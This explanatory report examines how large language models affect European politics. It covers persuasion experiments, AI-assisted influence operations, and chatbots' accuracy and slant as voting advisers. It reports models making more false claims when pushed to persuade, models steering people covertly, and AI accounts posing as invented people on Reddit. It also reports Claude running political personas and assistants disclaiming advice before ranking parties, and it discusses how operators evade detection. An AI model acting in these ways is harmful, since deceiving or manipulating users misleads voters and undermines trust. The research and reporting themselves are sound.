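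Campaigns usually reach voters through videos, however, and *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared models with videos. The study tested seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on 19,145 people in two experiments. Its main measure was the share of participants who supported a policy at all, so its figures are not comparable with movements on a 0 to 100 scale. On whether undocumented immigrants should pay the lower university fees reserved for a state's residents, a video of 30 to 60 seconds raised support by 13.5 percentage points, and the models raised it by 20.3 on average. On the minimum wage, the figures were 5.9 and 13.6, but the video failed to play, so Chen and colleagues adjusted a figure from an earlier experiment to estimate its effect.

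A conversation takes much longer than a 30-second video, which may explain some of the difference. The comparison between companies does not have this problem. In the second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the most minds (18.7 percentage points), followed by GPT-5 (15.6), Gemini 3 (14.7) and Grok 4 (11.8). The margins of error around these overall figures overlap, but the order was the same on both issues. Across both experiments, only one conversation included a refusal to argue for the assigned side.

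An instruction that makes one model more persuasive can make another less so. Instructing the models to rely on information raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points but lowered GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. A developer that tests its model with only one prompt may therefore miss half the effect, even if that prompt worked best in someone else's experiment.

Models may also have improved during 2025. An earlier study, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), found Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet no more persuasive than campaign videos. But the team had instructed the models to listen, show compassion and build rapport, as door-to-door canvassers do. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that this canvassing style worked worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive, so some of the apparent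 progress may come from better instructions.

### From opinions to actions

Someone who agrees with a cause may still do nothing about it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) therefore asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and electoral reform. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website, entered a name and email address, and agreed to receive messages from the organisation behind the petition. Compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, a conversation with a persuasive model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

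The combinations of model and instructions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Across all 15 combinations, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, or practically zero. Presenting facts about the issue changed opinions most but produced the smallest gain in signatures (16.2 points), while a mixture of techniques produced the largest (23.7). Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, whereas signatures came mostly from people who already did.

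A developer that measures only opinions could thus rank its models wrongly, and would overlook the danger that a model mobilises people who already agree. Signing a petition takes little effort, though, and the other action tested was also small. In the contest with professional canvassers, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers. When Hackenburg and colleagues offered participants a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

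### More claims, more of them false

Models change opinions largely by making many factual claims. In the 2025 experiments, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues used a model to check 466,769 such claims, having compared its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers, and rated 81% as accurate.

The settings that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to argue with information, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who disagreed at the start. Such a model would make about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate,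 compared with 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, in the average condition. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of roughly one.

The falsehoods themselves do not seem to persuade people. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, a senior author of both the *Science* and *Nature* papers, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent information, it was no more persuasive. This was a mild test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. A plausible explanation for the falsehoods is that a model pushed to supply more and more facts runs short of accurate ones.

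In all three countries, models that argued for the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims than models that argued for the left-leaning one, although Lin and colleagues had instructed both to stick to facts. Vargiu and Nai suspect that the models exploit imbalances in the information they contain. A developer that checks only average accuracy would miss this difference.

People are poor at noticing false claims in conversation. In the contest between models and experts, the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether participants felt that their partner had lied. Participants' sense of having learned a lot was also linked as strongly to false claims as to true ones.

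The same large number of claims can also correct false beliefs. Hackenburg and colleagues cite experiments by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) in which dialogues with a model reduced belief in conspiracy theories, an effect that lasted at a two-month follow-up. They also cite Luettgau and colleagues (2026), who found that talking to a model raised political knowledge as much as searching the web. But Costello and others have since shown that models can also convince people of conspiracy theories. Whether the public ends up better informed depends on who instructs the model and on what people would otherwise have read, and much ordinary political advertising is itself selective or misleading.

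### How long the effect lasts

Several teams questioned their participants again after weeks or months.

| Experiment | Immediate effect | Time until follow-up | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025, GPT-4o | about 9 points | one month | 36–42% |
| Lin and colleagues, United States | 2–3 points | one month | about a third |
| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | 0.36 on a five-point scale | five weeks | 57% |
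| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 12.9 points | five to ten months | 14% |

The last row amounts to 1.9 points, which is small but still distinguishable from zero. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer detectable.

How much this fading matters depends on the harm. A campaign that reaches voters in the last week before an election needs its effect to last only a few days, so the immediate effect is the relevant figure. The 1.9 points from one conversation would be a poor guide to gradual change in public opinion, because people may talk to the same assistant hundreds of times. Repeated conversations might add to the effect or only renew it, a question Hackenburg and colleagues leave to future research.

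### People who do not know that a model is persuading them

Lin's participants knew that the model would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's (2025) summary of the paper. Real campaigns seldom disclose that intent, so the experiments may understate how much a model could change the views of people who don't know it is trying to persuade them.

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) provides the best evidence on how strongly a conversation with a model can change political views. In the study, 3,208 Americans talked with GPT-4.1 about housing policy or with Grok 4.5 about one of 15 political topics. Some first read a short warning that models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. Without the warning, opinions moved 8.4 points toward the side the model argued for. The warning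 reduced this shift by 48%, and also telling people which side the model would take made no measurable further difference.

Knowing that the partner is a machine does not seem to make people harder to persuade. In the 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet told some participants that it was human and others that it was an AI, and the two versions were equally persuasive. In the contest with human experts, participants did not know whether their partner was a person or a model, and the models still moved them by about 13 points. A reminder that the model might have a motive did make people more resistant.

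At least in shopping, models persuade fewer people when they hide their motive. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) instructed models to steer customers covertly. The models succeeded with 40.7% of participants, 20.5 percentage points fewer than when they could persuade openly, but far more people were influenced than noticed the steering. Covert persuasion may have worked less well because an argument that must pass for neutral advice has to be weaker.

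A team from the University of Zurich tried covert political persuasion on people who had not agreed to take part in a study. Between November 2024 and March 2025, its AI accounts posted more than 1,500 comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to challenge their opinions. The team withdrew its draft paper after protests. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyses 1,532 of the comments and reports that 43% claimed an invented identity, such as a trauma counsellor or an immigrant. Users credited individual accounts with changing their minds between 6 and 12 times. The released comments do not show which model or method produced them, so they can't be used to estimate an effect size comparable with those from the experiments. They do show tactics that the controlled studies, which emphasised facts, hardly tested.

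### From the laboratory to a campaign

In the experiments, researchers paid people for their attention, which a campaign would have to win. Chen and colleagues tried to include the cost of winning it in their 2025 study. They estimated that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with a campaign's usual methods. But a campaign could expand its usual methods far more easily, because it can buy more advertising whenever it has the money, whereas few voters will agree to debate immigration with a stranger's chatbot. When the estimate was made, models were only as persuasive as videos. More persuasive models lower the cost per voter, but they don't make voters more willing to start the conversation.

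The experiments also gave the other side no chance to reply. During an election, voters hear from rival parties, journalists and relatives, and the rival parties can use models too. Lin's experiments suggest that opposing models might partly cancel each other out, since both sides' models were persuasive. The experiments could not show whether this happens, because each participant talked to only one side's model. If one side has a better model or reaches more people, the effects will not cancel out.

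A politically slanted assistant that people already use has little difficulty getting their attention. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate of 121 million daily users of the main chatbots in March 2025, and in 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues wrote that hundreds of millions of people talk with one each week, some of them about politics.

It is less clear whether the effect sizes carry over to ordinary use. Nearly all of them come from models told to win an argument, while someone who asks an assistant about pension reform usually wants an explanation. Some evidence suggests that explanations influence people too. According to Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), summaries that popular chatbots wrote in answering simple questions about historical events shifted readers' social and political opinions, although nobody had asked the models to persuade. Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots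 for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, adds that this happened even when the summaries were factually accurate, and describes the shifts as subtle. A developer that checks an assistant's answers only for false statements would miss this kind of influence.

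## Have AI-run influence campaigns changed public debate or elections?

There is no good evidence so far that an influence campaign run with AI has changed the result of a European election. Investigators have caught many campaigns that used AI models, most of which reached almost nobody. A few placed articles in real news outlets, and one provoked a member of the European Parliament into proposing an entry ban. Most of this evidence comes from the models' developers and the EU's diplomatic service, and both see only part of such activity.

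### What a model changes in a campaign

An influence operation needs genuine-looking accounts, material to post, a way to reach people, and people who react. AI models help a great deal in producing the material but much less with the other three.

Fake accounts were already cheap. In 2025 European police arrested seven people and dismantled a network behind 49 million of them, according to the European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS, 2026). Operators also buy or hijack old accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Facebook page renamed from "Farmtown5" to "Kenya Watchtower". A model can supply the profile picture and biography, but these were never the hard part of setting up a fake account.

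Language quality has changed more. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel that operators in Russia promoted. They prompted ChatGPT in Russian, asked mostly for English posts, and told it to remove any linguistic trace of their origin. They did not use ChatGPT for the institute's website, where an article calls Germany's former "traffic-light" government "the Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for traffic light. An attentive reader could notice that mistake, but would have found few like it in the posts.

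Models also make text almost free to produce, but text is a small part of the cost of an ambitious campaign. One user linked to Rybar, a Russian network with 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel, asked ChatGPT to help with plans for interference in Africa. The plans involved local agents, large events and spending of up to $600,000 a year on the biggest project.

How many people see a post depends mostly on who posts it. The same Rybar-linked user generated seven posts with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X. The most viewed post had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. This was not a controlled experiment, and the posts were worded differently, but wording alone is unlikely to explain a more than 2,600-fold difference in views.

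Models can hold conversations, which older tools could not, and so far criminals have used this ability more than propagandists. In a romance scam that OpenAI traced to Cambodia, a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist greeted Indonesian men who had clicked on an advertisement. It sent them on to Telegram, where staff using ChatGPT and automated replies pressed them for ever larger payments. OpenAI thinks the scam was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. Political operators have mostly just posted comments. In a campaign to defend Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina, the fake commenters mainly replied to articles that the same operation had written.

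### What developers have found

OpenAI rates influence operations from 1 to 6 on the Breakout Scale, which the investigator Ben Nimmo devised before joining the company. According to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*, a campaign in Category 1 stays within one community or platform, while one in Category 6 triggers a policy response or other concrete action, such as violence. Mainstream media coverage puts a campaign in Category 4. None of the first five operations that OpenAI reported, in 2024, scored above 2, but several in 2026 did.

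| Operation and report date | Likely origin | Languages or region | Audience observed | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolling Stone, February | Pakistan, Armenia, Uruguay and others | Spanish | A few hundred followers per page; some articles in regional news outlets | Low 4 |
| No Bell, February | Russia | English, for African readers | One page with 3,000 followers; articles on African news sites | Low 4 |
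| Fish Food (Rybar), February | Russia | Russian, English, Spanish | 57 to over 150,000 views per post in one batch | High 3 |
| Two campaigns on US technology policy, June | China | Mainly English and Chinese | Little or no engagement | 1 |
| International Burke Institute, August | Russia | Mainly English, some German | Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers | Low 3 |
| Bogus Bylines, October | Iran | English, Persian | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets | 4 for articles, 2 for comments |
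| Dark Clark, October | Russia | Latin America | Public comments by politicians | 5 |

The number of banned accounts is a poor guide to the size of an operation. OpenAI banned only one ChatGPT account in the No Bell case, but its user wrote under the byline of an invented expert, "Dr Manuel Godsin", who had 53 articles online. OpenAI gave no number for the two October operations, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*.

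Campaigns that got into existing news outlets reached more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts, according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Bogus Bylines, an operation that tried both, allows a fairly clean comparison. Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations* reports a rating of 4 for its articles by seven invented journalists and 2 for its comments. But a 4 means that an outlet published something, which is weak evidence of how many people read it. Johnson's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (2026) reports that the articles often drew few comments or shares.

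Dark Clark is the only operation that OpenAI has placed in Category 5, and its best-documented success had little to do with AI. By their own account, the operators impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Some Ukrainians admire Bandera as a fighter for independence, while many Poles remember that his movement killed Polish civilians. A Peruvian outlet reported one such event, a Polish outlet picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring Bandera's supporters from entry. Forging the invitations did not require generative AI. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for their superiors, and AI-generated fakes were a minority of their work.

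The same people also produced fake audio. Johnson describes one clip in which a supposed employee of Bolivia's state water company claimed that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, which the government then denied. If the clip was synthetic, it is a better example of a model contributing to a public effect, though a good voice actor might have achieved the same result.

### How far to trust the threat reports

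AI developers' threat reports start from what they can see of their own users' activity. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister that month. ChatGPT refused. Two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a progress report on the campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without its help. The user's reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese models running on the operators' own computers. OpenAI learned about this only because the user asked ChatGPT for help with editing.

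The operators' own claims are another weak source. Dark Clark's staff asked ChatGPT to find incidents in Latin America that they could take credit for, even ones they had no part in, and OpenAI could not corroborate everything they reported, as CNA notes. In the Takaichi case, evidence found online suggested that the campaign had failed. Videos on one YouTube channel had at most four views, and the most popular image found on the art site Pixiv had 108.

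Ratings can also be wrong. OpenAI originally put a Russian operation called Stop News in Category 3, largely because it seemed to have partnerships with British websites. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, and other researchers then showed that the partnerships were probably fictional, which OpenAI acknowledged. The original rating therefore overstated the operation's success. Errors that understate a campaign's success are harder to find, since nobody investigates a campaign they never noticed.

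Developers also have their own interests. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers campaigns against data centres and against OpenAI itself, and it presents the company's products as "democratic AI". It still gives the campaigns the lowest possible rating, which makes that finding more credible.

### European elections in 2025 and 2026

The EEAS recorded 540 incidents of foreign information manipulation in 2025, involving 10,500 channels. Ukraine was the target in 112 of them, France in 107, Moldova in 94 and Germany in 71. The analysts found signs of AI in 147 incidents (27%), up from 41 the year before.

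In the foreword, the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, calls this growth exponential. But the analysts report that much of the AI material was of low quality, that average viewers could easily recognise many of the videos as fake, and that engagement stayed low. They also warn that their sample is selective. For example, 88% of the recorded material came from X, partly because X makes data easier to obtain than most other platforms do.

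According to the EEAS, Russia targeted elections in Germany, Poland, Romania, Moldova and Czechia during 2025 and tended to follow the same sequence. Months before the vote, it attacked leading politicians with stories about corruption or illness. During the campaign, it focused on issues that already divided the country, such as immigration in Germany and refugees in Poland. In the last weeks, it tried to discredit the vote or scare people away from it. In Germany and Poland, it did this with warnings of terrorist attacks on election day. The campaigns also used AI. Russian accounts shared generated pictures of a burning, crime-ridden Germany, and videos impersonated real people before the Moldovan vote. In Czechia, hundreds of anonymous TikTok accounts spread pro-Kremlin messages.

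EEAS did not estimate how many votes this interference changed, and it can't be worked out from the results. Moldova's pro-European governing party kept its majority, but it might have won by more without the campaign. Poland's presidential run-off was much closer, with a margin of about 370,000 votes, so a campaign would have had to switch some 185,000 voters to decide it. It would have had to reach far more people than that, because very few people who see a post change their vote. For elections due in 2026, including those in Hungary and Sweden, EEAS offered only a forecast of similar interference.

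### Romania's annulled vote

Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate with little support in the polls, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 with about 23% of the vote, after a campaign that ran largely on TikTok. The Constitutional Court annulled the election on 6 December, objecting to undeclared campaign money and the opaque use of "digital technologies and artificial intelligence". People often present the case as proof that AI can steal an election, but the court did not determine how much the money or the technology had contributed.

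The intelligence documents that Romania had declassified two days earlier mostly described other activity. Around 25,000 TikTok accounts had become very active shortly before the vote. One user had paid $381,000 to people who promoted Georgescu, although the candidate declared no campaign spending. Influencers had posted scripted messages, and TikTok's recommendation system had spread them further. The Romanian outlet Snoop later reported that the National Liberal Party, which had its own candidate, had financed part of the influencer campaign that ended up helping Georgescu.

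To isolate the effect of AI, an investigator would need to know which posts a model had written, how many people TikTok would have shown them to without the paid promotion, and how those people would otherwise have voted. Nobody has published such an analysis. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, warned in January 2025 that courts should not annul elections on classified intelligence alone, and that violations in online campaigning are particularly hard to prove.

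The repeat election in May 2025 is a reason to doubt that manipulation explains most of Georgescu's success. The authorities had barred Georgescu from running and TikTok was under close scrutiny, yet George Simion, a nationalist who had backed Georgescu, won 41% in the first round before losing the run-off to Nicușor Dan. Many Romanians evidently wanted a candidate like Georgescu.

### Could AI agents imitate public opinion?

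The campaigns so far may be a poor guide to the next ones. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, which *Science* published in 2026, describe groups of AI agents that keep their identities and memories over time, work across platforms, vary their tone, adapt to reactions and need little supervision. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. One operator can run thousands of such agents.
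2. The agents behave differently enough to pass as separate people.
3. People judge what is normal to believe partly by what others around them seem to believe.
4. A fake majority can therefore move real opinion.

The technical claim at the start is the most plausible. Anthropic reported in April 2025 that a commercial operator had used its model Claude to run more than 100 political personas on X and Facebook. Claude wrote the comments and decided when each persona should comment, like or share. Tens of thousands of genuine accounts interacted with the personas, though no post went viral. The operations in OpenAI's reports needed far more human labour. The contractor in Pakistan who worked on the Rudnev campaign had instructions to post 20 times a day from each fake account and send daily progress updates.

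Passing as many separate people is harder than passing as one. A single persona can work, since editors on several continents have published work by invented journalists. But platforms detect networks by looking for accounts whose activity is too similar to be independent. The operators of the Takaichi campaign reported losing almost 200 accounts within days. Schroeder and colleagues reasonably expect agents with varied schedules and slang to escape this kind of detection, but they have no example of a large swarm that did.

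Psychologists have shown many times that people take cues from those around them, but it is much less certain that a crowd of strangers online can change a vote. The best field evidence, which Schroeder and colleagues cite, comes from Russia's 2016 Twitter operation. In that campaign, 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to its posts, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues see this as a sign of how limited human-run campaigns were. But the exposure was concentrated among people who were already strong Republicans, and ten times as many accounts would not necessarily have reached anyone else. To reach other people, AI agents would have to get into communities that weren't looking for them.

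Schroeder and colleagues call the harms they describe conditional. The harms depend largely on whether platforms reward coordinated posting, and people may turn to smaller groups or established news outlets if their feeds fill with machine-written posts.

### The sceptics' reply

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that fears about AI and misinformation are overblown because demand, not supply, limits the spread of misinformation. False stories were already plentiful and cheap to produce. Most people get their news from mainstream sources and see few false stories, while the minority who read many of them seek them out. Producing more false stories therefore does not attract more readers, and improving their quality adds little for people who already liked the crude ones.

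The view counts above fit this well. Matching the post with 150,000 views would take more than 2,600 posts like the one with 57. A model could write them in minutes, but the operator would need thousands of accounts with several hundred followers each, and those followers would have to be real people, different for each account.

The sceptics' argument is weaker for planted articles, which reach an audience that another outlet has already built. Fluent text helps these articles get past an editor. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said in the NPR report republished by KJZZ that an Iranian operation would have struggled much more with this a few years ago. Better text can therefore help an operation reach readers, at least through small outlets that are short of copy. The sceptics were also writing about material that people read, not conversations. A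 ten-minute conversation with a model can change views on policy considerably. If agents could start such conversations with voters who hadn't asked for them, old figures on the demand for fake news would be a poor guide to the effect. None of the operations in OpenAI's reports managed this.

### Why low engagement does not settle the matter

The count of failed campaigns leaves out the ones nobody caught, and careless operators are easier to catch. Linvill thinks Dark Clark's staff helped to expose themselves by putting internal memos into ChatGPT. A more careful team would run an open model on its own machines and work in private groups, where neither the developer nor outside researchers can count views. This doesn't mean a hidden campaign has swung an election. An operation large enough to move hundreds of thousands of votes would probably leave traces, but swinging a local referendum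 or a close mayoral race would take far fewer votes.

Public engagement can also be the wrong measure of an operation's success. Much of what the Chinese user described was harassment of dissidents, including a fake obituary and thousands of false complaints meant to get one critic's account restricted. Such harassment succeeds if it makes a journalist or an activist stop posting, even if no one else sees it.

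Influence campaigns may also reduce public trust, even when they are exposed. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some operators may welcome exposure, because people who learn that many accounts are fake may start to doubt the genuine ones, and opponents can dismiss a real person as a bot. EEAS likewise warns of "cognitive chaos". Neither measured the effect, and trust in media and government was falling long before chatbots, so it is hard to say how much AI has added to the decline. If they are right, though, announcing every failed campaign also damages trust, and a developer that publishes threat reports has to weigh that damage against the benefit of warning people.

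People with something to hide can exploit doubt about whether images and recordings are real. In August 2024 Donald Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a large crowd greeting Kamala Harris at Detroit's airport was AI-generated. The lawyers Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call the benefit of such denials the "liar's dividend". Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested it in experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, who read or watched reports of real political scandals. Politicians regained some support by dismissing written reports as misinformation, but the tactic mostly failed against video. The experiments took place before convincing AI video was common, so video may now be less effective at countering false denials.

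## What happens when millions get their news and voting information from a few assistants?

About 8% of people use generative AI to get news in a given week, according to the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), for which YouGov questioned 18,921 people in nine countries in August and September. Only about 1% call it their main source. Far more people see AI-written answers without asking for them, mostly in search engines, where 57% had come across AI during the previous week, according to ECO's *Só 8% das pessoas usam IA para notícias* (2026). In the six countries with earlier figures, the use of AI for news rose from 3% in 2024 to 6% in 2025 and 9% in 2026. ChatGPT and Gemini dominate, with 34% and 24% of people using them every week.

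Only three of the nine countries (Denmark, Finland and France) belong to the EU. A broader survey in the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) put weekly use of chatbots for news at 10%, up from 7% a year earlier. Southern and Eastern Europe were among the regions driving the growth.

Surveys about politics give much more varied figures, mainly because they ask different questions. mitk.am's *Եվրոպացի ընտրողները ընտրությունների վերաբերյալ տեղեկատվություն ստանալու համար դիմում են արհեստական բանականությանը* (2026) reports on a survey of 5,113 people in Britain, Denmark and Germany by Louise Luxton and Timea Balogh of the University of Strathclyde. *From chatbots to the ballotbox*, by Luxton, Frelin and colleagues, describes a survey in the week before Scotland's election in May 2026. Arab48's *روبوتات الذكاء الاصطناعي نشرت معلومات مضللة خلال الانتخابات الاسكتلندية*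 (2026) covers a poll of 2,005 British adults that the think tank Demos published the same month. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) covers the United States.

| Question | Who answered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Have you used a chatbot for any political purpose? | Britain, Denmark and Germany, ages 18–24 | 65% |
| The same | Ages 65 and over | 15% |
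| Have you used a chatbot or AI search for election information? | UK voters | 20% |
| Did a chatbot help you decide how to vote? | Scotland | 7% |
| Are you using chatbots for information on this year's elections? | US adults | 8% |

The 7% in Scotland is probably the most relevant of these figures for harm to an election, because it is larger than the margin in many close races.

Luxton and Balogh found, contrary to their expectations, that the heaviest political users of chatbots also trusted traditional media most. Many used a chatbot to check something they had read elsewhere. Having other sources should limit the damage from a wrong answer. However, ECO reports that 72% of people who use AI for news trust its answers.

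### How often the answers are wrong

The largest test of news answers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) by the EBU, the association of Europe's public broadcasters. Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages and assessed about 3,000 answers. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. According to Particle.news' *Global Study Finds AI Assistants Misstate News in Nearly Half of Responses*, 31% had serious sourcing errors, such as crediting a claim to the wrong outlet. Major inaccuracies, such as invented details or outdated facts, appeared in 20%.

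The share of answers with major accuracy problems (20%) is a better measure of harm to readers than the share with any significant problem (45%). The larger figure includes wrong attributions, which matter a great deal to broadcasters but may still leave the reader with a true belief. Counting sourcing problems also affects how the assistants compare. beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content* reports that Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than twice the rate of any other assistant, largely because of poor sourcing. The broadcasters are also an interested party, since they compete with assistants for audiences and EBU members are pressing regulators to enforce the law on assistants.

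The test was a second round, after a smaller one that the BBC ran in early 2025. The BBC's results improved somewhat between the two. The EBU then looked for ways to keep testing on a rolling basis, but the published figures are for models that the companies have since replaced.

Demos tested newer versions before the Scottish election. It put 75 questions about three real constituencies to five free services, and 34% of the answers contained errors. Some assistants gave the wrong election date, invented scandals, or wrongly said that voters needed identification at the polling station. The companion chatbot Replika made errors in 56% of its answers, ChatGPT in 46%, Gemini in 22% and Grok in 9%, though Grok linked to poor sources. Gemini had performed worst in the broadcasters' test, but its error rate here was less than half of ChatGPT's, so a developer can't take one audit's ranking as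 a general measure of accuracy.

Error rates are also weak evidence of what people end up believing, because people who don't ask an assistant may find false information elsewhere. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau et al., 2025) compared chatbots with web searches and concluded that the move to chatbots may not increase belief in misinformation. This is the strongest evidence against alarm about ordinary use. It is consistent with Demos's results if assistants answer well on widely discussed issues but badly on local details, such as the name of a candidate in one constituency. That seems likely, though neither study tested it.

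### Small languages, new parties and local elections

The EBU found that assistants misrepresented news in every language it tested, so the problem isn't confined to small languages. But there is little evidence on how much worse assistants might perform in Estonian or Maltese than in German. Democracy Reporting International's *Inconsistent and Unreliable* compared six chatbots on the German election in German and English, both large languages. In Spain, the party that assistants recommended most was the same in Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque.

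The amount written about a subject may affect chatbots' answers more than the language of the question does. Before the Dutch municipal elections of March 2026, the national data protection authority found that chatbots systematically overlooked local parties (NL Times, *Dutch regulator warns AI chatbots ignore local parties ahead of municipal elections*). The Netherlands is well documented, but journalists write much less about a party that exists in one town. *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly* (Erikson, 2026) gives the same explanation. An assessment that covers all 24 official languages but only national politics would therefore miss some of the worst errors.

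### Asking an assistant how to vote

Dutch voters have long used online voting aids, which ask for a user's views on a list of statements and match them with the parties' positions. Before the general election of October 2025, the data protection authority tested whether four chatbots could do the same job. According to Euronews (2025), it created 200 voter profiles for each party and compared the chatbots' advice with that of two established aids.

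*AP warns* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025) reports that the chatbots put one of the same two parties first in more than 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in over 80%. The test used an equal number of profiles for each of 15 parties, so a perfect adviser would have put those two first about 13% of the time. According to Dutch News' *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025), the far-right PVV came first in 30% of cases and the green-left alliance GroenLinks-PvdA in 25%, as the chatbots directed voters from the rest of the right and the left to these two parties. Other parties hardly appeared, even in advice to voters who agreed with them completely. According to AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, the centrist D66 was one of the parties that barely appeared. It went on to win the most votes, so the chatbots' advice evidently did not decide that election.

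The Civil Liberties Union for Europe ran a similar test in Hungary in 2026. Eva Simon's *What Happens When AI Gives You Voting Advice?* explains that the researchers took five sets of beliefs, each matching one party exactly, and gave each set to ChatGPT and Gemini ten times for each of two kinds of question. The assistants usually recognised supporters of Fidesz, the governing party. But when ChatGPT received the views of a supporter of Tisza, the main opposition party, it failed to recommend Tisza in 90% of tests, according to Digital Trends' *Yet another study says AI is bad for elections*. 96% of the two assistants' answers included a party that was not on the ballot.

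With ten runs per profile and question, that 90% probably means nine runs, so the exact figure deserves little weight. The direction is still striking, since Tisza won two-thirds of the seats. The researchers found no sign that anyone had deliberately created the imbalance. Tisza rose to prominence only after 2024, so much of the models' training text would have described a Hungary in which the party hardly mattered. The researchers did not claim that the imbalance affected the election result.

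Both assistants often began by saying they could not tell anyone how to vote, then ranked the parties anyway. Simon suspects that this careful opening makes the advice look more trustworthy. Refusal rates vary widely between companies. Researchers at the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya (UOC) asked five assistants 61 questions, such as which party to choose if housing is the main concern, in each of four languages, for a total of 1,220 queries. UOC's *Can AI decide how I vote?* reports that ChatGPT recommended a party in 43.2% of cases and Grok in 35.8%, while Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity declined in more than 90%. Every platform recommended the governing Socialists, PSOE, most often.

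The Spanish result is harder to interpret than the Dutch one. A voter who cares about housing could reasonably choose any of several parties, so there is no correct answer to compare with. The Dutch and Hungarian profiles each had a correct answer, which the assistants missed.

### Three ways to measure political slant

A model can produce wrong matches without leaning to one side. Researchers mostly test for such a leaning with questionnaires, paired prompts or users' judgements, and the results often conflict.

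Stephanie Brandl and colleagues had the models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and other assistants fill in a candidate-test questionnaire from the 2022 Danish election, as a voter or candidate would. All came out at the centre or left of it, close to the Social Democrats and the green party The Alternative, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026). Colleagues in Germany, Norway and the Netherlands found much the same. But when Brandl's team asked chatbots to recommend parties to invented voters, they disproportionately recommended the Red–Green Alliance on the left, the Moderates in the centre and Liberal Alliance on the right. In the Dutch test, the far right came top most often. A model's answers to a questionnaire are therefore a poor guide to the advice it gives.

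They are not very stable either. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger et al., 2024) showed that models give different answers when they have to pick from a list than when they can reply freely. Hardly any users make an assistant pick from a list, so the free replies matter more.

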